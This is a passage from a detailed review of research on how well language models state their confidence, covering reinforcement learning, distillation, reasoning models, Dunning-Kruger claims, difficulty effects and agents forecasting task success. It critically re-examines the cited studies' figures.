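| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
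|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but both lowered ECE, and only DPO clearly lowered AUROC. The researchers attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. That explanation fits the four tasks with fixed options, where the sum of accuracy and ECE (again a stand-in for mean confidence) averaged 0.984 in the original model, 0.994 after either GRPO or DPO, and 0.909 after supervised training. The two reward-based methods therefore seem to have pushed label probabilities even closer to certainty while ECE fell.

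The explanation doesn't account for the results on trivia questions answered without documents. GRPO hardly changed accuracy there (54.2% to 54.4%), but ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.869. The training data included exercises in which the model judged its own answers, so GRPO may have made it better at judging them.

These exercises also make the supervised training result harder to interpret. Log loss on correct "Yes" and "No" labels directly trains the confidence measure. The test used the same seven tasks as the training, so calibration error on unfamiliar tasks may be higher than the reported ECE of 0.034. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's developer had already trained it with GRPO, so the experiment shows the effect of further reinforcement learning on an already sharpened model.

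The supervised result therefore tests whether a round of supervised training after reinforcement learning can repair calibration. For maths and trivia, the researchers used the model's own correct answers as training examples. Training on the model's own solutions to the maths problems raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the original solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

The practical benefit was clearest when a program retrieved documents only for trivia questions where the model's confidence in its answer was below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with retrieval from 25% to just 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. With the repaired model, the share rose from about 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the repaired model got 95% of the possible accuracy gain while retrieving documents for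 58% of questions.

Finished models differ in how well calibrated they are on these tasks. Before any extra training, GLM4 9B had an average ECE of 0.041 on the four tasks with fixed options, compared with 0.254 for Gemma 3 4B.

Stated confidence can respond differently to GRPO. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 1 after each answer. On multiple-choice chemistry questions, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0% to 74.5% and lowered its ECE from 0.587 to 0.169. The sum of accuracy and ECE barely changed, from 0.897 to 0.914, so almost all of the improvement in ECE came from accuracy. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the sum rose from 0.830 to 0.950, which suggests that stated confidence increased.

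### What writing out the reasoning does

Chain of thought can disturb calibration even without reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the sampled confidence of base models was well calibrated for short answers but not reliably calibrated after a chain of thought. Their loss-based theory predicts this, because a model can't easily know the result of a calculation before doing it.

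Base models are underconfident on school maths. Suppose a model solves a word problem in 60% of its attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the others. Its most common answer is right, but its sampled confidence in that answer is only 0.6. If every problem in the set is like this, the model's most common answer is always right, so the model is underconfident by 40 percentage points.

This underconfidence applies to the most common answer among many attempts. A single reply is right 60% of the time, as the confidence suggests. Sampled confidence can also be too high if the model repeats the same flawed method, because all the attempts then agree on a wrong answer and the confidence is close to 1.

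If a chain of thought concludes that the answer is B, the model will usually give the letter B nearly all the token probability, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Another chain might have reached a different answer, but a single chain doesn't show that uncertainty. This is an extreme case of Kim and Kang's finding that the same answer's token probability depends heavily on the text before it.

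### Conflicting results on reasoning models

Neither of these effects determines how confident a reasoning model says it is when asked. Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six question sets, and found that the reasoning model's stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Calibration improved as the chain of thought went on, and worsened when the researchers removed passages in which the model tried alternatives or backtracked. Non-reasoning models also improved when examples in the prompt led them to reason in this way, so part of the benefit seems to come from the reasoning rather than from the training that encourages it.

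Mei and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. The reasoning models they tested often stated confidence above 85%, particularly for wrong answers, and deeper reasoning made them more overconfident. Examining their own chains of thought improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice!*, also found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. Their task was unusual, however, because the models had to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Recent reasoning models got 48.7% of these judgements right, while a system that searched for evidence got 89.3%.

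Some of the conflict between studies comes from differences in what they compared. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models are better calibrated than similar models without long reasoning. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models are still overconfident, which can be true even if they are better calibrated than other models. Reasoning models are also usually more accurate, which lowers ECE by itself.

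The disagreement about length is harder to resolve. Yoon and colleagues followed confidence within a chain of thought, while Lacombe and colleagues compared runs with different budgets. Reasoning may improve calibration while it is producing new evidence, such as a failed check or a plausible alternative, and after that only raise confidence. That would also explain the poor results on expert confidence, since a model can't deduce what a panel of scientists concluded. Testing this would require varying reasoning length on both factual and mathematical questions, with the same models and the same confidence prompt.

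### Copying a teacher that has seen the answer

Distillation can transfer a teacher's certainty to a student that doesn't have the teacher's information. Zhang and colleagues studied a form of on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from replies that it writes itself. The teacher is the same model with help in its prompt. In one method, SDFT, the help is a correct demonstration. In another, SDPO, it is a successful attempt at the same question. Training then works as follows:

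1. The student sees only the question and writes a reply that ends with its stated confidence.
2. The teacher, with the help in its prompt, assigns probabilities to each token of that reply.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token, including those of the confidence.

The teacher has seen a correct answer, usually followed by a confidence close to 1.0, so it assigns high probability to confidences close to 1.0. The student learns to write the same confidences without having seen the answer.

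Let μ(x) be the student's chance of solving question x, and μ_T(x, z) the chance given additional information z. The average of μ_T over everything z might reveal equals μ(x), so extra information doesn't create a bias by itself. The bias arises because training selects helpful information, which raises the average of μ_T above μ(x). If the student solves a question 40% of the time and the teacher solves it 98% of the time, copying the teacher's confidence would make the student overconfident by 58 percentage points.

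The help also makes the teacher's replies less varied, lowering their average entropy by the amount of information the help carries about the reply. Training pushes the student towards this narrower distribution, which should sharpen its token probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on the chemistry questions and on a tool-use task, where the model chooses a function to call and supplies its inputs. Each cell below shows mean stated confidence, with overconfidence in percentage points in brackets.

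| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.897 (58.7) | 0.972 (48.1) | 0.935 (12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 (32.4) | 0.996 (32.0) | 0.973 (31.1) |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | 0.831 (49.3) | 0.882 (43.0) | 0.949 (31.9) |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 0.911 (36.7) | 0.981 (30.5) | 0.985 (30.5) |

Mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as the theory predicts. Accuracy rose by more in each one, so overconfidence fell according to the paper's own figures, although the paper states that it grew.

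The evidence of harm is stronger for tasks outside the training data. When the researchers trained a model with SDFT on one task and tested it on the other, ECE rose in all four cases. The increase was large for Olmo on chemistry (0.492 to 0.574) but only 0.005 to 0.014 in the other three cases. A student's new certainty may therefore carry over to tasks on which it has gained little or no skill.

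Confidence can also become almost constant. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. On tool use, SDFT lowered this share from 0.396 to 0.085 for Qwen3-8B. When they trained the model on chemistry and then on tool use, the share fell to zero.

Their correction, CaOPD, changes only the stated confidence in the training examples. The student attempts each question several times, typically eight, and a program calculates the share of attempts that are right. That share replaces the stated confidence in both the student's reply and the teacher's prompt. If six of eight attempts are right, both show 0.75. Distillation is otherwise unchanged, so the student still learns the teacher's reasoning.

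On tool use, Qwen3-8B was overconfident by 32.0 points after SDFT but underconfident by only 0.7 points after CaOPD, with no loss of accuracy. ECE fell only from 0.321 to 0.228, however, so large errors in both directions must have been cancelling out. On chemistry, CaOPD made the model underconfident by 11.8 points. The correction transferred better from tool use to chemistry than the other way around. After training on tool use, the model's ECE on chemistry was 0.358 with CaOPD and 0.599 with SDFT. After training on chemistry, its ECE on tool use was 0.307 with CaOPD and 0.329 with SDFT, and its mean confidence with CaOPD was still 0.954 at 65% accuracy.

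### Is there a "scaling law of miscalibration"?

Zhang and colleagues also distilled Qwen3 models of six sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. After SDFT, mean stated confidence was close to 1.0 at every size. CaOPD made confidence rise with accuracy, but it overcorrected the smallest model, which was right about 58% of the time with a mean confidence of about 0.3. They describe this as faithfully reflecting the model's limits, but it is underconfidence of nearly 30 points.

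From these results and a test of 12 leading models, the paper proposes a "scaling law of miscalibration", according to which greater capability doesn't cure overconfidence. The 12 models answered the chemistry questions without any extra training:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.6% | 0.974 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.7% | 1.000 | 43.3 |
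| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 1.000 | 42.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.0% | 0.979 | 37.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 0.984 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.9% | 0.989 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 0.608 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4% | 0.929 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 0.997 | 27.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 0.874 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 0.802 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 0.838 | 0.0 |

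These figures don't support a law. Overconfidence falls from 50 points for the least accurate model to zero for the most accurate, and its correlation with accuracy is about −0.78. Much of that decline could come from higher accuracy alone, which fits the four Gemini models, whose mean confidence is at least 0.98 regardless of accuracy. For those four, the weaker claim that capability alone doesn't make confidence more informative is reasonable.

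But it isn't true of all 12 models. Four of them have similar accuracy, from 71% to 73%, but their overconfidence ranges from 7 to 28 points. The four OpenAI and Anthropic models are less overconfident than the other eight, even though one of the four, GPT-5.2, is no more accurate than several very overconfident models. Differences in post-training could explain this, but the comparison can't identify which stage is responsible. It also can't show that distillation caused the overconfidence, because the models differ in many other ways.

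## Are more capable models better at saying how sure they are?

More capable models usually state confidences closer to their accuracy, mostly because models of every size tend to state high confidence and more capable models are right more often. Shen provides the clearest evidence. He tested 11 open models from three families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,271 school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from his shuffled version of TruthfulQA, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

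The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets. Accuracy varied far more:

| Model | Accuracy, ARC | ECE, ARC | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | ECE, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
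| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 24.8% | 0.539 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 41.6% | 0.425 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 50.7% | 0.401 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 23.7% | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 41.2% | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 67.1% | 0.262 |

In every family, the smallest model has the highest ECE on both sets. Accuracy alone predicts these models' ECE fairly well. A model that stated 0.90 confidence for every answer would have an ECE of |0.90 − accuracy|. At the accuracies in the table, this formula differs from the measured ECE by 0.044 on average and 0.113 at most, while the measured values range from 0.023 to 0.687.

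On ARC-Challenge, the Llama models' stated confidence rose with size, but much less than their accuracy did. The sum of accuracy and ECE (a stand-in for mean confidence) rose from 0.81 to 0.92, while accuracy rose by 49 points. The prompt's wording doesn't seem to explain why confidence varied so little. When Shen reworded it for three of the models on TruthfulQA, their median confidence was still 0.90 to 0.95, although their accuracies ranged from 27% to 78%.

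Shen also tested whether a system could use stated confidence to decide when to pass a question to a person. He chose a confidence threshold for each model using 200 separate questions from each set. He accepted a threshold only if he could be 95% sure, after allowing for the number of thresholds he had tried, that at most 20% of the answers above it would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set passed, and none passed when the limit was 10%.

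| Combination that passed | Share answered without deferring | Error rate on those answers | Error rate on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

On ARC-Challenge, the two models passed because they were accurate enough to answer nearly everything. Stated confidence helped substantially only in the last row, where deferring more than half the questions cut the error rate by a third. The thresholds also transferred badly from ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA, where all five models Shen tried exceeded the 20% limit by 1 to 31 percentage points.

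### Are the weakest models the most overconfident?

In psychology, the Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate their performance the most. Some researchers claim that language models show the same pattern. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) gave each of four models 6,000 questions from four benchmarks and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The last column below shows overconfidence divided by the highest value possible at that accuracy.

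| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 0.995 | 18.6 | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 0.860 | 10.6 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 0.979 | 27.0 | 93% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 0.957 | 72.4 | 94% |

Kimi K2 had by far the largest gap, in percentage points, between mean confidence and accuracy, but its mean confidence was lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, the most accurate model. Both models' mean confidence was close to 100%, so they were almost as overconfident as their accuracy allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was also the least informative about whether its answers were right, with a correlation of 0.011.

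The data also appears to contain errors. Kimi K2 scored 3.9% on trivia and 6.6% on HellaSwag, a test with four options on which random guessing scores about 25%. A program that failed to read many of its answers would explain these scores better than incompetence. The standard deviations reported for two models' confidence are also impossible. Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence has a reported mean of 86.0 and a standard deviation of 41.0, but on a scale from 0 to 100, numbers with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 34.7. If Kimi K2 is excluded, the most accurate of the three remaining models isn't the least overconfident.

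*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tests six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Models were also more overconfident about rarely used languages, such as COBOL and Prolog, than about Python and JavaScript.

These comparisons fit the claim, but the paper's correlations don't test it. The researchers measured confidence in two ways. They had the model state a number, as is usual, and they also had it say which question in every pair it was more confident about, then turned those choices into chess-style ratings. Their main correlations relate accuracy to the difference between these two measures, which isn't overconfidence. The correlations are positive, so this difference was larger where performance was better.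 The figures for the six models also match those for the 37 languages exactly, including a p-value of about 0.00000002. With only six models, a rank correlation of 0.775 would have a p-value of about 0.07, so someone probably copied the row.

The researchers leave open whether the effect is purely statistical, a question psychologists have long debated about people. One possible statistical explanation is regression to the mean. Suppose a group of models has an average accuracy of 60%, and each model's mean confidence is only half as far from 60% as its accuracy is. A model that is right 30% of the time then has a mean confidence of 45%, making it overconfident by 15 points. A model that is right 90% of the time has a mean confidence of 75%, making it underconfident by 15 points. Whenever confidence follows accuracy only loosely, the weakest model looks the most overconfident, even if the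 group, like this one, has no bias on average.

Regression to the mean would make the strongest models underconfident, whereas a fixed high confidence would make models overconfident by an amount that shrinks towards zero as accuracy rises. Shen's results fit a fixed level better, since even his best model's confidence was about 13 points above its accuracy on TruthfulQA. Bad luck on the test, which also makes a model look both weaker and more overconfident, has far too small an effect to explain differences of 50 points. With 617 questions, luck typically changes accuracy by at most 2 points.

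The weakest models are often the most overconfident, which matters to anyone who takes their stated confidence literally. But this doesn't show that weak models are worse at judging themselves, since a model that states the same confidence for every answer gives no information about which answers are right, however accurate it is.

### Hard questions and easy questions

A model can have low accuracy because it is less capable or because the questions are hard, and the two are easy to confuse. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports a preregistered study (one with analyses chosen in advance) of this effect in 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek R1 and several versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama.

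Across all the question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The gap between the two varied widely from set to set. On logic problems from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam, the models were right 59% of the time with a mean confidence of 84%. On reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam, they were right 94% of the time with a mean confidence of 82%. They were slightly more confident on the LSAT problems, even though they got those wrong about seven times as often. All of the 11 models except Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest, were underconfident on both the SAT questions and a set of easy science questions.

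These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the true probability. For a guess of k years and a margin of r, it is:

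P = Σ S_i × q_i, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that they die at that age if they reach it. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess falls within the margin. If that probability is 20%, the difficulty is 0.8. This measure doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of what is hard for a language model.

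Mean stated confidence was 34.2% with a margin of 1 year, while the true probability averaged 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models were more confident when the wider margin made the task easier, but their confidence rose by less than the true probability did.

LifeEval is also useful for comparing models, because nearly all of them made about equally good guesses. Ten of the 11 scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, where the best possible score was 56.8%. Differences in accuracy therefore can't explain much of the difference in calibration:

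| Group | Mean score | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 0.535 | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 0.665 | 0.150 | 0.732 |

The slope is how much overconfidence increases as difficulty goes from 0 to 1. It would be about 0 for a model whose confidence followed difficulty perfectly and about 1 for a model that ignored difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, the oldest Anthropic model in the study, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence of about 0.80 hardly depended on the margin. DeepSeek R1 had a slope of 0.053. The reasoning models also gave finer-grained confidence numbers, which had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

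Some models may have done well because they remembered the life tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check each answer's reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but hardly any in those from the two Claude reasoning models. Memory doesn't explain the whole advantage, because when the researchers kept only answers without such evidence, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of 0.037 and a slope of 0.177, compared with 0.084 and 0.598 for GPT-4o.

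Reasoning may not explain it either, since the reasoning models are generally newer and differ from the chat models in other ways. The chat and reasoning labels are also unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers classed as a chat model, had a low slope of 0.192 and solved 96.5% of the LSAT problems. The two Claude reasoning models solved 42% and 45%, closer to the chat models. The study does show that some models state much better probabilities than others at the same accuracy, at least on a question where the model has information about how hard the task is.

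That condition may matter, because the margin in LifeEval is part of the prompt, while the difficulty of an exam question is much less obvious. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen et al., 2025) tested three older models on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high school, college and expert level. GPT-4o answered 94.8% of the high school biology questions correctly and 35.0% of the expert chemistry questions. The sum of its accuracy and ECE fell only from 0.977 to 0.835, so its confidence probably fell much less than its accuracy. The paper also found that people's confidence, taken from published data, was more sensitive to difficulty than the models' confidence.

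### Telling right answers from wrong ones

If weak models are bad at judging their own work, their confidence should have a lower AUROC as well as a higher ECE. There is some evidence of this for stated confidence. In Shen's study, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had AUROCs of about 0.5. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.655 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. But greater capability didn't guarantee a higher AUROC. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509.

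In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*, Plaut and colleagues (2025) studied 15 chat models. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) better in the more accurate models, but calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Plaut and colleagues therefore expect discrimination, but not calibration, to improve as models become more capable under current training methods.

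Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, reached a different conclusion. They tested five models on TruthfulQA, MMLU and a set of medical entrance exam questions, and had another prompt ask each model to judge its own answers. They tried nine ways of scoring confidence. The simplest was P(True), here the probability of "Yes" when they asked whether the answer was factual, informative, unbiased and safe. Others had the model compare four of its own answers, sometimes with "None of the above" as a further option. These averages are over the three sets:

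| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 35% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 31% | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Kapikiran and colleagues base their main claim on the best-scoring method for each model and dataset. This favours a finding of stability, because choosing the highest of nine noisy results raises all the scores and can hide a model's weaknesses. For example, Ministral's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.57 with P(True) and 0.62 with its best method. But even with P(True) for every model, AUROC didn't rise with accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B did no better than chance on this measure, possibly because it normally reasons before answering and the test took its verdict immediately. GPT-OSS-120B also graded every model's answers, including its own.

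The paper's "Calibration-AUC" is an ordinary AUROC, so the result shows only that small models can rank their answers by likelihood of being correct about as well as larger ones.

Part of the disagreement with Plaut and colleagues may come from lucky guesses. Shen, like Plaut and colleagues, used multiple choice, whereas the models in Kapikiran and colleagues' study answered in their own words. Suppose a model can answer 10% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, with the same high confidence in every answer of the first kind and the same low confidence in every guess. It gets 32.5% right, but most of its right answers are lucky guesses with the same confidence as its errors, so its AUROC is about 0.65. A model that can answer 80% of the questions, with confidence assigned in the same way, has an AUROC of 0.97. If both models wrote their own answers and lucky guesses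 were impossible, both would have an AUROC of 1. Multiple choice can therefore make weak models seem worse at judging their own answers than they are.

The comparison can also unfairly favor weak models. A weak model may match a strong one on AUROC just because its answers are easier to judge, as Kadavath and colleagues found with smaller models. Having every model judge the same pool of answers would avoid this problem, but it would no longer measure how well each model judges its own answers.

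### Leading models

Newer and stronger models don't all express confidence the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. All the outcomes became known after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Each model answered yes or no and gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that the outcome would be "yes".

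Nel concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 with its highest reasoning setting had the highest ECE. His data suggest another explanation. A model that answers "no" should give a number below 50, but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50 only once. It evidently gave its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes". Several others seem to have done this some of the time:

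| Model | Accuracy | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Published ECE | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |

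The last column avoids the problem by counting 10% for "yes" as 90% for "no", so it measures confidence in the answer under either reading. All five models are still overconfident, and Claude Opus 4.5 is still the best calibrated, but GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst. In the published reliability data, GPT-5.2's accuracy is only 33.7% on the 104 questions where its number was above 90, but that figure seems to be the share of outcomes that were "yes". By Nel's count of errors, about 72% of GPT-5.2's answers at that level were right.

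Some of the bins are also very small. Claude Opus 4.5's top bin contains 20 forecasts, 14 of which came true, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The models' accuracies, which range from 64% to 69%, are too close together to show how calibration changes with capability. Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six newer models as agents that searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions. Each model attempted every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with many irrelevant ones added. The models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

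When the models were given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5, and 82.9% of the answers were right. Fable 5 stated a confidence of at least 90 for 97 answers. Its confidence in those averaged 94.5, and 94.8% of them were right. When irrelevant documents were added, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged 98.4 across the answers it rated at least 90, and 81.4% of those were right. For Fable 5, the average was 93.5, and 88.9% were right.

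Fable 5 looks much better calibrated, but this may be partly because it habitually states lower confidence. Sánchez also gave most of the models an easier quiz about charts, on which both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were right 97.1% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence was 0.979, close to its accuracy, while Fable 5's was 0.893, about 8 points too low. Neither model's confidence changed much between the quiz and the harder document questions, where Fable 5's mean over all its answers was 0.918, slightly higher than on the quiz. However, Fable 5's stated confidence was still somewhat informative. When given only the relevant documents, it was right on 65% of the 20 answers to which it gave a confidence in the 80s.

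The results are also uncertain because Sánchez's grading program sometimes marked right answers as wrong when they used an unexpected format, such as a different way of writing a date. Across the six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the larger folder had a stated confidence of at least 80, but this share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. If some of the answers marked wrong were correct, the models were also less overconfident than the original grading indicated.

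Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the expert test on which QwQ-32B was about 59 points overconfident, is also a risky source of trends, because its creators kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Accuracy therefore started very low, and as it rises, calibration error should fall even if stated confidence doesn't change.

### Is overconfidence greatest in the middle?

None of these studies shows that overconfidence peaks at intermediate capability. However, Xu and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Sanchez and Dunning suggesting that people with intermediate knowledge may be the most overconfident. People who have learned a little about a subject may gain confidence faster than they gain competence, while beginners may recognize that the subject is unfamiliar to them.

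Most of the evidence suggests that confidence is already high in the weakest models, which doesn't fit this pattern. The pattern requires confidence to start low, rise faster than accuracy up to the middle of the capability range, and then rise more slowly. In Shen's data, overconfidence is largest at the smallest size in all three families. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 12 leading models, overconfidence was also highest where accuracy was lowest.

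A possible trace of a peak appears when one asks how overconfident a model is relative to the maximum its accuracy allows. Dividing each ECE in Shen's data by the share of wrong answers gives these figures, from the smallest model in each family to the largest:

| Family | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 75%, 63%, 92%, 36%, 28% | 81%, 72%, 95%, 69%, 60% |
| Llama | 74%, 66%, 68% | 72%, 73%, 81% |
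| Gemma 3 | 92%, 82%, 63% | 88%, 92%, 80% |

Qwen2.5 3B, the middle size in its family, comes closest to full certainty on both sets, but Llama shows no such peak and Gemma shows only a slight one on TruthfulQA. A quirk in the 3B model's training would explain the pattern just as well as its middling capability would. High certainty also isn't the same as high overconfidence. On ARC-Challenge, the 3B model's ECE was less than half that of the 0.5B model.

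The LSAT results in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* are only a weak further test of whether overconfidence peaks as accuracy rises. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 97%, but no model scored between 46% and 95%, which is most of the range where a peak would have to appear. The least accurate model, Claude Haiku 3, was overconfident by 38 points, and three models with accuracies from 34% to 38% were overconfident by 50 to 55 points. That could be the start of a peak, but DeepSeek V3, at 35%, was overconfident by only 29 points. The set had 86 usable questions, so differences of a few points in accuracy could be luck.

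Multiple choice may also hide a peak in overconfidence, if one exists, because it forces the weakest models to answer every question and lets them get some right by chance. On open questions, a very weak model might instead give low confidence or decline to answer, which would make it less overconfident than a middling one. A good test would use many models with the same post-training, spread evenly from low to high accuracy, on open questions with several levels of difficulty. It would also have to report confidence on wrong answers separately.

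## Can agents predict which tasks they will complete?

An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps. It takes an action, such as searching the web, running a command or editing a file, and reads the result before choosing the next action. Its estimate of its chance of success can determine whether it starts the task, carries on, or asks a person for help. Making this estimate is different from rating an answer because the work is unfinished or hasn't begun, so the agent has to forecast what it will do, how its software will respond, and whether it will repair its mistakes.

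An agent can be well calibrated about each step of a task and still be overconfident about completing it. If a task takes 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of going right, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^20, or about 36%. An agent that reported 95% confidence throughout would overestimate its chance of completing the task by 59 points. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues for this reason that ordinary ECE is poorly suited to long tasks, since one failed step can ruin an attempt regardless of the confidence in the others. The calculation assumes that no mistake can be repaired, but agents often recover, which makes completion even harder to predict.

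All the estimates in this section are stated confidences.

### Forecasts before a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) begins with the simplest case, a single attempt at a short programming task. The researchers asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and had them attempt the tasks in separate runs. They switched off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task in its hidden chain of thought before giving an estimate.

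Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would have very serious consequences. Most still did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

The researchers ranked the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve too. Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either measure. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

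### Choosing tasks when failure costs money

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code passed the tests and lost $1 if it didn't. Each model could see all its earlier contracts and their outcomes. The researchers ran 512 sequences, one for every possible arrangement of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so the model could solve half of the tasks overall. Accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable tasks would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

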